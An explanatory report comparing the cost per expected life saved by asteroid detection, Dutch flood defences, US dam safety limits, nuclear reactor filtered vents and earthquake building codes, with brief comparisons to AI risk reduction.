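Detecting asteroids saves few lives unless someone can act on the warning. In September 2022, NASA tested deflection by crashing a spacecraft, DART, into an asteroid about 150 metres across. The test cost about $325 million and shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. With years to decades of notice, a similar mission could plausibly deflect an asteroid of about that size heading for Earth.

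The DART test is weaker evidence that we could deflect asteroids large enough to disrupt the global climate, whose impacts account for about 95% of the remaining expected casualties. An asteroid a kilometre across has about 300 times the mass of DART's target (own calculation, assuming equal density), so a single spacecraft like DART would barely move it.

Governments would probably have enough warning to deflect a large asteroid. In a simulation that the National Research Council cites, astronomers usually had a decade or more of warning for asteroids over 140 metres. For smaller ones, they often had only weeks or months, which is enough to evacuate people but not to deflect the asteroid. Governments might have to launch a mission before they were sure the asteroid would hit, and they might hesitate.

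The chance that deflection would work is uncertain, so the table uses three values for it. The search is assumed to cost $1 billion in 2017 dollars ($1.28 billion in 2024 dollars), all paid at the start, and to lower the risk by 100 deaths a year from year 11 to year 100.

| Discount rate for lives | World, deflection certain | World, 50% chance | World, 10% chance | US residents only, 50% chance |
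|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $140,000 | $280,000 | $1.4 million | $6.8 million |
| 3% | $560,000 | $1.1 million | $5.5 million | $26 million |
| 7% | $1.8 million | $3.5 million | $18 million | $84 million |

*Cost per expected life saved, in 2024 US dollars. Own calculation. US residents make up about 4.2% of the world's population.*

With a 50% chance of deflection, for example, the search saves 100 × 90 × 0.5 = 4,500 expected lives. Discounting at 3% reduces these to about 1,150, so a cost of $1.28 billion comes to about $1.1 million per discounted life saved.

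Deflection adds little to the expected cost, because governments will probably never have to pay for it. The Council estimated that a 140-metre asteroid hits Earth about once every 30,000 years, a chance of about 0.3% per century. Even a $10 billion mission would therefore add only about $30 million per century (own calculation). False alarms could raise this somewhat.

### Is the search worth it?

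Stokes and colleagues valued a statistical life at $2.08 million worldwide (about $2.7 million in 2024 dollars). This is a fifth of the US figure, because people in poorer countries can pay less for safety. At that value, the search is worth its cost at a 3% discount rate if deflection has at least a 21% chance of working. At a 7% rate, the chance must be at least 66% (own calculations).

If only American lives are counted, the result depends more on the discount rate. With a 50% chance of deflection, the search costs less per life saved than the transport department's $14.2 million figure if future lives are not discounted, but more if they are discounted at 3% or 7% a year. Americans would pay for the whole search, though about 96% of the benefit would go to people in other countries.

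These figures leave out property damage. Stokes and colleagues assumed $1.77 million of damage per death, based on nearly 5,000 natural disasters from 2004 to 2013. With that assumption, a 3% discount rate and a 50% chance of deflection, the damage avoided worldwide would be worth about twice the cost of the search, so the lives would be saved at no net cost. If a quarter of the avoided damage were in the United States, the cost per American life saved would fall from $26 million to about $13 million (own calculations).

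But storms and earthquakes are poor guides to the property damage from an impact that kills mainly through famine. Most buildings outside the blast area would survive, although the economic losses could be enormous. It's safer to treat the property savings as a reason to think the table's figures are too high than to subtract a precise amount from them.

On the other hand, the table understates the cost per life because it is based on a risk that stays at 180 deaths a year without the new search. Existing telescopes would keep finding asteroids, so some of the 100 deaths a year credited to the new search would be prevented anyway. If existing telescopes would eventually find the asteroids behind half of those deaths, the new search would cost at least $2.2 million per life instead of $1.1 million, before crediting it for finding those asteroids sooner (own calculation).

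NASA's 2003 study overstated the case for searching for asteroids. It calculated that a $203 million telescope in low Earth orbit would return 204 times its cost over a century. It assumed that any threatening asteroid found early enough could be stopped, and it valued everyone in a flooded area as if they would die. It also seems to have adjusted future benefits only for inflation, although it called this discounting. In one example, a yearly benefit of $106.7 million in 2018 and one of $134.2 million in 2026 both become $69.5 million in 2003 dollars.

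Correcting all three mistakes, with a 3% discount rate and a 50% chance of deflection, reduces the return to about 14 times the cost (own calculation). The telescope still easily passes the test, so the study's conclusion holds.

### Why was the first search so cheap?

The first search, the Spaceguard Survey, aimed to find 90% of near-Earth objects over a kilometre across by the end of 2008. Objects this large are the easiest to see, and there are fewer than 1,000 of them, compared with about 25,000 over 140 metres. They also posed most of the danger. In the 2017 estimates, asteroids between 0.8 and 2 kilometres across account for about three quarters of the deaths expected if nobody had searched (own calculation).

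Around 2010, the United States spent about $4 million a year on the search, according to a National Research Council passage quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Three things to know about asteroids, certain death from the sky (eventually)* (2016). At that rate, ten years of searching would cost $40 million. The next table compares that ten-year search with the two later proposals, using the same 3% discount rate, 50% chance of deflection and timing of benefits.

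| Search | Expected deaths a year, before and after | Cost | Cost per life, 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search, ten years to 2008 | 1,011 to 88, from global disasters only | about $40 million (2010 dollars) | about $5,000 |
| Search proposed in 2003 | 155 to about 15 | $236–397 million (2003 dollars) | $250,000–420,000 |
| Search proposed in 2017 | 180 to 80 | $750 million–2 billion (2017 dollars) | $830,000–2.2 million |

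*World, with US spending only in the first row. Costs per life are own calculations.*

The $5,000 estimate is rough. It excludes spending by other countries and the US Air Force, and it includes some asteroids that astronomers already knew about among the search's discoveries. Even if the true cost was ten times as high, the first search would have cost about a twentieth as much per expected life saved as the next one would.

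The two later rows use different damage models, which explains part of the increase between them. The cost has risen since the first search mainly because the cheapest risk reductions have already been made. A new search has to find many more asteroids that are smaller and fainter, and each adds less to expected deaths.

Expected deaths understate how much the searches reduce the chance of a very large disaster. In the 2017 model, completing the proposed search barely changes the yearly chance of an impact with at least 10,000 casualties, but it makes an impact with at least a million casualties about 100 times less likely. A risk-averse government therefore has a reason to pay more than the table suggests.

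### Did the government think these lives were worth so little?

Congress set the 140-metre target in 2005, but the National Research Council complained in 2010 that governments had been unwilling to pay for a concerted effort. The search proposed in 2003 would have cost at most $420,000 per expected life saved worldwide, so the delay suggests that the United States placed a very low value on these lives.

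Inadequate funding for the search isn't strong evidence that the government valued lives at less than its official figure, because it may have cared mainly about Americans. If only American lives are counted, the 2003 search would have cost about $6 million to $10 million per life saved at a 3% discount rate, and $19 million to $32 million at 7% (own calculations, 2024 dollars). An official who used the higher rate could have rejected the search while still valuing an American life at the official figure. But that doesn't explain why Congress ordered the search and then failed to fund it adequately. Neglect of rare events seems a more likely explanation, as it does for pandemics.

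### What makes asteroids a useful comparison?

Of the programmes covered so far, asteroid detection is the most similar to AI risk reduction in that most of its expected benefit comes from a tiny chance of preventing deaths on a global scale. The search will almost certainly save nobody, but the money will still have been well spent if the estimated probabilities are right.

Astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact by counting asteroids and checking the results against craters. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so the similarity in scale doesn't make an AI estimate as reliable as an asteroid estimate.

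Jason Matheny's 2007 paper *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* puts the cost of asteroid defence much lower, at a few dollars per life-year. Besides the people an impact would kill, he counts the future generations who would never be born if humanity died out, whom the other costs per life given so far leave out.

Counting future generations greatly lowers the cost per life-year saved. Suppose that humanity would otherwise survive for another million years with a population of 10 billion. Extinction would then destroy 10,000 trillion life-years. If the 8 billion people alive today have 40 years left on average, they account for 0.32 trillion of those. A programme that costs $3 per life-year with future generations included would cost about $94,000 per life-year if we counted only people alive today (own illustration, without discounting). Future people may well deserve this weight, but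 then a fair comparison would also have to count the descendants of people saved by seat belts and vaccines.

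## How safe must flood defences and dams be, and at what price per life?

In 2008 a Dutch government committee recommended making all the country's large dikes at least ten times safer. The work costs about €7 million per life saved in the three regions where economists later found it worthwhile, and would have cost about €110 million per life in the rest of the country (own calculations, in roughly 2010 euros). The government limited the tenfold plan, but it also capped every resident's risk of drowning, even where meeting the cap costs much more than €7 million per life. American dam agencies set similar limits on the chance of disaster.

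### When does a higher dike stop paying?

The North Sea flood of February 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands and cost about a tenth of the country's yearly output. Engineers planning the new dikes asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high to build them. No practical height would stop every flood, so van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, looked for the height that minimises the cost of the dike plus the expected flood damage. Up to that height, each extra centimetre costs less than the flood damage it is expected to prevent.

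He assumed that a flood destroys everything behind the dike, and that each extra centimetre of height cuts the chance of a flood by the same percentage. At the Hook of Holland, about 25 extra centimetres halved that chance.

Suppose a flood would destroy property worth €10 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected damage is €10 million a year, or €500 million in present value when discounted at 2%, the interest rate minus economic growth. Raising the dike costs a fixed €50 million plus €40 million per metre.

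| Height added | Yearly chance of flood | Building cost | Expected damage, present value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | €0 | €500 million | €500 million |
| 50 cm | 1 in 4,000 | €70 million | €125 million | €195 million |
| 100 cm | 1 in 16,000 | €90 million | €31 million | €121 million |
| 125 cm | 1 in 32,000 | €100 million | €16 million | €116 million |
| 150 cm | 1 in 64,000 | €110 million | €8 million | €118 million |

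*Own calculation for an invented dike, at constant prices.*

Van Dantzig's formula gives the exact answer:

> Best height to add = (1 ÷ a) × ln(a × present value of damage ÷ cost per metre)

Here a is the rate at which the chance of a flood falls per metre of height, about 2.77 if each extra 25 centimetres halves that chance. The best height is 1.28 metres, where one more centimetre costs €400,000 and prevents €400,000 of expected damage.

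Counting the value of lives makes little difference to the best dike height. Doubling the estimated flood damage raises that height by 25 centimetres, and increasing the damage by a tenth raises it by about 3 centimetres (own calculations). Van Dantzig saw that any value of life he considered acceptable would barely change the height. He thought of basing the value on what the state already paid to prevent deaths at railway crossings and in factories, but found that those sums varied greatly and became very large for dangers that caught the public's imagination.

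He tried doubling the material damage to allow for deaths. He wrote that this implied about 100,000 guilders per life for the 1953 flood, which he thought far too much for a general norm. But dividing the 1.5 to 2 billion guilders of damage by 1,800 deaths gives about 1 million guilders per life, or roughly $3 million in 2024 dollars at the exchange rate of the time (own calculation). He concluded that the authorities, not scientists, should choose the allowance for deaths.

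Van Dantzig's solution to the model was also mathematically incorrect and didn't properly deal with the timing of later dike work, according to *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam and colleagues, 2014). As a country gets richer, a flood destroys more, so the acceptable chance of one should fall over time. Starting work is expensive, so raising a dike by a large amount every few decades costs less than raising it a little each year.

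### How the Dutch combine economics with a limit

The standards set after the 1953 flood were based only partly on economics. The committee applied van Dantzig's approach to central Holland and arrived at a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year. For other coastal areas it compared potential damage but ignored the cost of the dikes. Kind (2014), in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, found that the resulting standards were too low along much of the Rhine and Meuse and relatively high on parts of the coast.

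The law in force since 2017 starts from the individual. A resident's yearly chance of dying in a flood may not exceed 1 in 100,000. ENW, a Dutch network of flood-protection experts, gives the formula:

> Yearly chance of death = chance of flood × share of people present who die × (1 − share evacuated)

If 35% of people would leave in time and the flood would kill 1% of those who remain, the dike is allowed to fail about once in 650 years (own calculation). In a small, deep polder (low land enclosed by dikes), a flood may kill 10% of those who remain. If nobody there can leave in time, the dike is allowed to fail only once in 10,000 years.

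The government compares the standard needed to meet the individual limit with the standard from a cost-benefit analysis and uses the stricter one. The individual limit determines the standard for about a third of the dike sections. For six sections in the southwest, the standards also reflect the large number of people a flood could kill.

The cost-benefit analysis values each death at €6.7 million, a figure from a survey of Dutch households, and discounts at 5.5% a year. That value is roughly $10 million in 2024 dollars (own calculation), similar to the American values and about three times the British one. Kind rounds it to €7 million and Eijgenraam and colleagues to €6 million.

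### What do safer dikes cost per life?

Making every area ten times safer would have cost €11.5 billion. Eijgenraam and colleagues recommended higher standards in only three regions, which would cost €3.7 billion. They estimated this would prevent about €200 million of expected losses in 2017, rising to €400 million a year by 2050. The other €7.8 billion would have returned only about 1% in its first year.

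To calculate a cost per life, we need the share of flood damage that comes from deaths. Kind estimates that deaths, injuries and other human losses make up about 30% of flood damage on average. In the table, we count all of that as deaths, valued at €7 million each.

| | Three regions | Rest of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work | €3.7 billion | €7.8 billion |
| The same cost per year, at 5.5% | €204 million | €429 million |
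| Other losses prevented per year | €140 million | €55 million |
| Lives saved per year | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| Net cost per life saved | €7.4 million | €112 million |
| In 2024 US dollars | about $11 million | about $170 million |

*Netherlands, euros of about 2010. Own calculation from first-year benefits.*

By 2050, the work in the three regions would save lives at no net cost, because the other losses it prevented each year would exceed its yearly cost. The rest of the plan would have cost about as much per life saved as air marshals did in the original American estimate.

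Individual areas differ far more. Along the Rhine side of the Gelderse Vallei, a flood would cause about €23 billion of economic damage and 298 deaths, and making the dikes ten times safer would cost €14 million. If the chance of a flood equals the old legal standard of 1 in 1,250 a year, the expected damage avoided exceeds that cost within a year. In the west of Zeelandic Flanders, where a flood would kill 11 people, the same improvement would cost €280 million. If the chance of a flood there equals the old standard of 1 in 4,000 a year, that is about €6 billion per life saved (own calculations).

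These prices depend heavily on the starting risk. Kind reports that actual flood probabilities were on average two to five times higher than the old standards suggested, partly because engineers had underestimated how often water erodes channels under a dike. If the risk in western Zeelandic Flanders were five times higher, the work would still cost about €1.2 billion per life (own calculation). Where the old standard was close to the economic one, the same correction could change whether the work is worth its cost.

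The limit on individual risk can also be expensive. Kind calculates that a flood at Alem, a village on the Meuse, would kill 14 of 479 people, and that the economically efficient standard there is a 1 in 500 chance of flooding per year. Keeping each resident's yearly risk of death below 1 in 100,000 would require cutting that chance to about 1 in 2,900. The extra protection would cost roughly €44 million per life saved (own calculation, assuming each tenfold cut in risk costs the same). So the Dutch will sometimes pay over six times their official value of a life to give people in small villages the same minimum protection as people in cities.

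### How dangerous may a dam be?

Dam engineers use frequency-and-deaths charts, called F-N charts, to plot the yearly chance of an accident against the number of people it would kill. The vertical axis usually gives the chance of an accident that kills *at least* a given number of people. Each step along either axis is a tenfold increase, and a sloping line separates tolerable risks from intolerable ones.

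The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns large dams in the western states, uses a slightly different version that plots the chance of each type of failure. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) contain three thresholds. The yearly chance that a dam fails should be below 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths should be below 0.001 a year, so a dam that would kill 100 people should fail less than once in 100,000 years. Once the yearly chance of failure is below 1 in a million, a higher death toll no longer strengthens the case for more safety work, because further reductions in risk become uneconomic.

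The Bureau of Reclamation describes the US Army Corps of Engineers' corresponding guidelines as analogous to its own. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets limits for the dams it regulates in its *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016). It uses the same figure of 0.001 expected deaths a year and limits the most exposed person's yearly risk of death to 1 in 10,000, ten times the Dutch limit. Owners must meet these limits whatever the cost, except in extraordinary circumstances. The bureau treats its thresholds more loosely, as points above which the case for action gets stronger.

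The bureau justifies its limit of 1 in 10,000 a year by pointing out that the average American's yearly chance of dying is about 90 times higher. This comparison makes the limit look stricter than it is for young people. A 25-year-old's yearly chance of dying is closer to 1 in 1,000, so living below a dam at the limit could raise it by up to a tenth (own calculation).

Neither set of guidelines specifies a price per life. To see what the thresholds imply, suppose a dam has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing each year and each tenfold cut in that risk costs $50 million.

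| Deaths if the dam fails | Required yearly chance of failure | Cost of upgrade | Average cost per life | Cost per life of the last tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $167 million | $167 million |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $30 million | $167 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | $150 million | $4.5 million | $167 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | $150 million | $450,000 | $17 million |

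*Own calculation for an invented dam, in US dollars at constant prices, at a 3% discount rate. It leaves out property damage, which would lower the costs.*

For a dam whose failure would kill 100 people, the upgrade costs $30 million per life saved, about twice the US transport department's official value of a life. At a 7% discount rate, it costs $71 million per life saved.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

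Meeting a limit may not be enough, because British safety regulators also require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". This rule requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject any measure whose cost exceeded its benefit.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive divides risks into three zones. An activity whose risk is in the top zone is normally not allowed, whatever its benefits. Risks in the bottom zone are broadly acceptable. In between, the rule applies, and the higher the risk, the more its owner must be willing to spend on reducing it.

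How far spending should exceed the benefit is partly a matter of judgement. FERC describes Australian dam guidance, based on the British approach, that suggests spending up to about ten times the benefit when a risk is just below the limit and about three times the benefit when it is near the bottom of the middle zone. At the British value of about £2 million per life (2020 prices), this means spending up to about £20 million and £6 million per life. A measure costing £10 million per life would therefore be required for a risk near the limit but not for one that is already almost acceptable (own calculation).

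American agencies have borrowed the phrase but apply it less strictly. FERC recommends that dam owners calculate how disproportionate the cost is, but doesn't set a maximum ratio. The Bureau of Reclamation interprets "practicable" to include "low-hanging fruit", and would not rebuild a whole spillway to reduce the chance of failure from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million.

This multiplier depends on how high the risk is, so it could apply to a worker who faces a high risk alone. It is separate from any premium for large disasters.

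### Should a death count for more when many die at once?

The bureau's thresholds contain no such premium. In the table above, the last tenfold cut costs $167 million per life whether the dam would kill 10 people or 1,000. Above 1,000 deaths, the 1-in-a-million floor means the agency requires less spending per expected life saved. FERC calls for special scrutiny of dams in this range but doesn't set a higher price per life.

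A steeper line on the chart would put a premium on preventing deaths in larger disasters. If ten times as many deaths had to be 100 times less likely, a dam that would kill 100 people would have to fail less than once in a million years. The last tenfold cut in the chance of failure would then cost $1.7 billion per life (own calculation). TU Delft's *Optimization Example* describes a similar proposal from 1997 to weight damage quadratically in van Dantzig's model.

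One argument for a premium is that people seem willing to pay it. The Dutch survey put the value of a life at about €6 million for floods, compared with €2.5 million for road accidents. Eijgenraam and colleagues interpret the gap as strong aversion to flood risk. They also note that residents have no direct control over flood protection and see it as the government's job. Either of these could explain the higher value even if the number of simultaneous deaths didn't matter.

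A better argument is that damage grows faster than the size of the disaster. Van Dantzig observed that the more land a flood covers, the fewer resources remain for housing people, finding them work and reclaiming what was lost. At some point the country could no longer recover. This is a good reason to spend more on preventing the largest floods, but an analyst can count the extra damage directly. An analyst who also raises the value placed on each death may count that damage twice.

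Risk aversion justifies a premium on large losses to a household, even if only one household suffers them. Kind assumes that a flood would cost a household half its consumption and that the government would compensate it for three quarters of that loss. Using a standard formula for how much people dislike large losses, he adds 8% to material damage. If the government compensated only half, he would add 41%. With no compensation, the same formula gives about 370% (own calculation). A government can therefore reduce this premium by promising to share the loss, but it cannot compensate people who die in the flood.

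The main argument against paying more per life to prevent deaths in disasters is that it can save fewer people. With €70 million, a government could save ten people in separate accidents at €7 million each. If it were willing to pay €14 million per life in disasters, it might save only five with the same money. It would also be hard to explain to the families of people who died in separate accidents why their relatives' lives were valued less.

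A premium that keeps rising with the number of deaths also soon becomes absurd. If a disaster is weighted by the square of its death toll, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people counts as much as a million separate deaths, although the expected number of deaths is only one (own calculation). An AI catastrophe could kill far more people than any dam failure, so squaring the deaths would justify spending almost any amount to prevent one. A fixed premium for social collapse is defensible.

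### How much protection do people actually get?

Many governments set weaker flood standards than the Dutch. Eijgenraam and colleagues give the American standard as a 1 in 100 chance of flooding a year. If a flood killed 1% of residents and nobody evacuated, that standard would allow each resident a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of dying in a flood, ten times the Dutch limit (own calculation).

The lower standard of 1 in 100 may make economic sense in some places. Kind found that the efficient number of years between floods for a Dutch area is about 38 times the damage from a flood divided by the cost of making the dikes ten times safer. By this rule, 1 in 100 is enough only where a flood would cause damage of less than about three times the cost of that improvement (own calculation). Densely populated areas usually have much more to lose. In 2006, a panel recommended a standard of 1 in 500 for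 such areas in the United States.

The Dutch have also not yet paid for all the safety that their law requires. In the early 2010s they were spending about €1.5 billion a year on flood protection, or roughly €90 per resident (own calculation). The Delta Programme, the government's flood protection plan, sets 2050 as the deadline for giving everyone behind the dikes the 1-in-100,000 level of protection. A resident whose risk stayed at five times that limit from 2017 to 2050 would face an extra chance of death of about 1 in 760 over the whole period (own calculation). Some delay is unavoidable because large dike projects take 15 to 25 years, but a limit that need not be met for 33 years is weak evidence of what a government will pay now.

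Federal dam limits in the United States apply to only a small share of dams. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that federal agencies own about 3% of the more than 90,000 dams in the national inventory. Private owners, local governments and utilities own most of the rest, and states regulate most dams. Even for its own dams, the Bureau of Reclamation says that funding isn't based on estimated risk alone, and it can leave a dam above the threshold if it has a well-founded case for waiting.

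## How safe must nuclear plants and buildings in earthquake zones be, and at what price per life?

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident, or to their risk of dying of cancer. American building standards accept about a 1% chance that a new building will collapse in an earthquake within 50 years. Designing a new building to meet such a limit usually costs little, but adding protection later can cost far more. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC's staff wanted filters on 31 reactors, which we calculate from the staff's best estimates would have cost about $230 million per life saved, in 2024 dollars.

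### The 1986 safety goals

Before 1975 nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk, so regulators judged designs by whether they could withstand a set of hypothetical accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led an advisory committee to ask for numerical goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the seven years of argument that followed.

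The first goal covers people within a mile of the plant's boundary. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. The second covers people within 10 miles and applies the same percentage to cancer deaths. Accidents kill roughly 1 in 2,000 Americans a year and cancer about 1 in 500, so the goals allow added risks of about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year (own calculation). The Dutch flood limit of 1 in 100,000 is five times looser than the cancer goal.

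Both goals limit the risk to an individual, however many people live nearby. The NRC chose 0.1% because it expected that neighbours would have no special concern about the plant at that level. It added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

Engineers can't easily work out how a single valve or pump affects a neighbour's risk of cancer, so the NRC also uses simpler benchmarks. The yearly chance of severe core damage at a reactor should be below 1 in 10,000. If the core is damaged, the chance that the containment building also fails should be no more than about 1 in 10. If all of the roughly 94 American reactors were exactly at the first benchmark, one would suffer severe core damage about every 106 years on average (own calculation).

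To get a licence, a plant must provide "adequate protection", but it need not meet any of these numbers. In 1990 the commissioners noted that a sample of plants did better than the health goals required, but thought the calculations too uncertain to use as legal requirements. The NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. Beyond that level, it can generally impose a new safety measure on an existing plant only if the measure substantially increases safety and the increase justifies the cost.

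In 1980 the advisory committee suggested spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and $5 million to avert an early death, or about $3.8 million and $19 million in 2024 dollars (own calculation). It also proposed giving large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths would count as about 4,000. The final policy included neither the prices nor the extra weight.

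### The price of a dose of radiation

To compare the cost of a safety measure with its health benefits, the NRC puts a price on radiation. It measures the total dose in person-rem. One person-rem is one rem, a unit of radiation dose, received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. The second version of NUREG-1530, which the NRC published in 2022, calculates the price from a VSL and the risk of fatal cancer:

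> $9.0 million × 5.8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem ≈ $5,200 per person-rem (2014 dollars)

The value of $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars is about $6,900 in 2024 dollars. If an accident exposes 10,000 people to 0.1 rem each, the total dose is 1,000 person-rem. That dose causes 0.58 expected deaths and counts as a loss of $5.2 million in 2014 dollars (own calculations).

The price has been set rather arbitrarily. In 1975 the commissioners found published values between $10 and $980 per person-rem, saw no consensus, and adopted $1,000 as an interim measure. The agency still used $1,000 in 1995, although consumer prices had nearly tripled since. It then raised the price to $2,000, based on a VSL of $3 million, and kept it there for about two more decades.

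The formula assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. This matters a lot for reactor accidents because most of the expected deaths come from small doses to many people.

### Should reactors have filtered vents?

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 drew attention to 31 American boiling-water reactors with similar types of containment. In a severe accident, operators may have to vent radioactive gas to stop pressure from bursting the containment. A filter on the vent would trap much of the radioactive material.

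In 2012 the NRC's *Evaluation of Options* compared two improvements to the vents the agency had already ordered. A vent strong enough to work after core damage would cost about $2 million per reactor. With a filter, it would cost about $15 million, plus $1.1 million to operate over 25 years. Staff estimated a 1-in-50,000 chance each year of core damage in which the vents would help, and repeated the calculation with a chance ten times higher.

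The filtered vent had expected benefits of only $1.3 million per reactor. About three quarters of that came from avoiding property damage and other economic losses. Subtracting those savings from the cost gives the following prices per life.

| Measure | Yearly chance of core damage | Lives saved per reactor | Cost per life, 2012 dollars | Cost per life, 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger vent | 1 in 50,000 | 0.047 | $30 million | $41 million |
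| Stronger vent with filter | 1 in 50,000 | 0.089 | $170 million | $230 million |
| Adding the filter to a stronger vent | 1 in 50,000 | 0.042 | $325 million | $440 million |
| Stronger vent | 1 in 5,000 | 0.47 | no net cost | no net cost |
| Stronger vent with filter | 1 in 5,000 | 0.89 | $6.5 million | $8.9 million |
| Adding the filter to a stronger vent | 1 in 5,000 | 0.42 | $24 million | $32 million |

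*United States. Own calculation from the staff's costs and doses, with 5.8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem and a 3% discount rate.*

By the best estimates, equipping all 31 reactors with filtered vents would have cost about $500 million and saved about four lives over 25 years, without discounting (own calculation). If core damage were ten times more likely, the filtered vent would still have failed the test at $2,000 per person-rem but would pass at the later price of $5,200. The filter itself would remain expensive, because the stronger vent alone provides more than half of the benefit for an eighth of the cost.

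Staff recommended the filter anyway. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements* concluded that the filter was a cost-justified safety improvement once factors without a dollar value were included. Operators who open a vent deliberately breach the last barrier between the reactor and the public, and a filter would partly replace it. Operators might also vent explosive hydrogen sooner if they knew the gas was fairly clean. Foreign regulators seemed to agree, since slides that NRC staff prepared for the commissioners showed that 38 of 44 foreign boiling-water reactors had filters or had committed to installing them.

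The quantified estimate might also have been far too low. In one pessimistic simulation, pools and sprays trapped little of the radioactive material, and the accident caused $33 billion of damage. If that were the typical accident, a filtered vent would cost about $5 million per life saved even at the lower chance of core damage (own calculation, 2012 dollars). But some people the staff consulted thought a filter would cost $30 million to $45 million, two or three times the staff's figure.

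The commissioners were wary of letting unpriced benefits decide the matter, and the NRC asked its staff for earlier cases in which such benefits had justified a measure that failed the quantified test. ENR's *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation* reported that in March 2013 the commissioners ordered the stronger vents at all 31 reactors but postponed a decision on filters. Only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, voted to order filters immediately, according to Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013), a press release from critics of the decision.

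Two years later the staff changed their minds. In *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, Satorius (2015) explained that a more detailed analysis had found a lower chance of core damage, and that pumping water into the damaged reactor or its containment would prevent many containment failures without a filter. The risk of fatal cancer was already less than a tenth of what the 1986 goal allows, so a filter could not count as a substantial improvement. In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3–1 against even seeking public comment on filters, according to the office of Senator Markey (2015), who wanted them.

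The goal therefore became a reason to stop adding protection. Britain's "reasonably practicable" rule, by contrast, can require cheap improvements to a plant that already meets its limit. The 1986 goals also don't cover contaminated land, even though losing homes and farmland can be one of the worst effects of a nuclear accident.

The commissioners' decisions put only loose bounds on how much they valued a life. Rejecting the filter implies that they valued a life at less than $325 million, and accepting the stronger vent implies at least $30 million if they relied on the best estimate alone.

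### How the 2025 executive order could change the price

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The order required the agency to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer, and the rule that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". It also required the agency to weigh the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. Proposed rules were due within nine months and final rules within 18, by November 2026.

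The order did not itself replace the 1986 goals or the price of $5,200 per person-rem, but that price depends on the assumption the order criticises. If the NRC decided that doses below some threshold cause no cancer, it would have no reason to pay to prevent those doses.

Satorius found that most of the cancer risk came from long-term exposure to low doses, after people returned to lightly contaminated areas. If only a tenth of the averted dose counted toward that risk, the same filtered vent would cost about $1.7 billion per life saved instead of $170 million (own calculation, 2012 dollars).

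Even a large error in the other direction would affect the safety goals less. If low doses were five times as dangerous as the staff assumed, the calculated cancer risk near these reactors would still be below the goal, because the original estimate was less than a tenth of the goal.

### Designing buildings for earthquakes

American engineers once designed buildings for a level of shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Buildings designed this way were not equally safe everywhere, because rarer earthquakes cause shaking only slightly stronger than the design level in some regions but much stronger in others.

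Since 2010 the main American design standard, ASCE 7, has aimed for a similar risk of collapse across the country. Engineers estimate how often each level of shaking will occur and how likely a building is to collapse at that level, then multiply the two and add up the results to get the overall risk. They adjust the strength of the design until an ordinary building has about a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years. Near some major faults, the standard limits the shaking engineers must design for, so the chance can be higher. Hospitals and other essential buildings must be safer.

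A 1% chance of collapse in 50 years is about 1 in 5,000 a year. Someone who spends a quarter of their time in the building, and has a one-in-five chance of dying if it collapses while they are inside, has a yearly risk of dying this way of about 1 in 100,000 (own calculation). That is the same as the Dutch limit for floods.

Meeting the target is cheap in a new building because the engineer can include more steel and stronger connections in the design. Meeting it in an old building can cost more because contractors may have to open up walls and foundations, and the occupants may have to move out during the work.

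Suppose a $20 million building holds 200 people, each there a quarter of the time, and a collapse kills a fifth of those inside. Reducing the chance of collapse over 50 years from 5% to 1% saves 0.4 expected lives. If better design achieves this by adding 1% to the construction cost, each life saved costs $500,000. If the same improvement is made after the building is finished and costs 30% of its value, each life saved costs $15 million, or $30 million if the building will last only another 25 years. The inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration, and the calculation leaves out discounting and savings from less damage.

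Some retrofits are still good value. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimated in 2019 that the earthquake retrofits it studied, mostly simple work on houses, save about $13 for every dollar spent. It estimated that adopting modern earthquake codes for new buildings saves $12 per dollar.

### Retrofitting hospitals in California

Most of the roughly 65 people killed by the 1971 San Fernando earthquake died in hospitals, some of which collapsed. In 1973, California passed an earthquake safety law for new hospital buildings. After another damaging earthquake in 1994, it required owners to strengthen, replace or close older ones. By 2030, hospitals generally must be able to keep treating patients after a major earthquake, although the state has given some of them more time.

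In 2019 the research institute RAND estimated that meeting the 2030 requirement would cost $34 billion to $143 billion, or about $42 billion to $175 billion in 2024 dollars. At the US transport department's VSL, the work would have to save roughly 3,000 to 13,000 lives to justify that cost (own calculations). For comparison, a government scenario for a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in southern California projected about 1,800 deaths from all causes.

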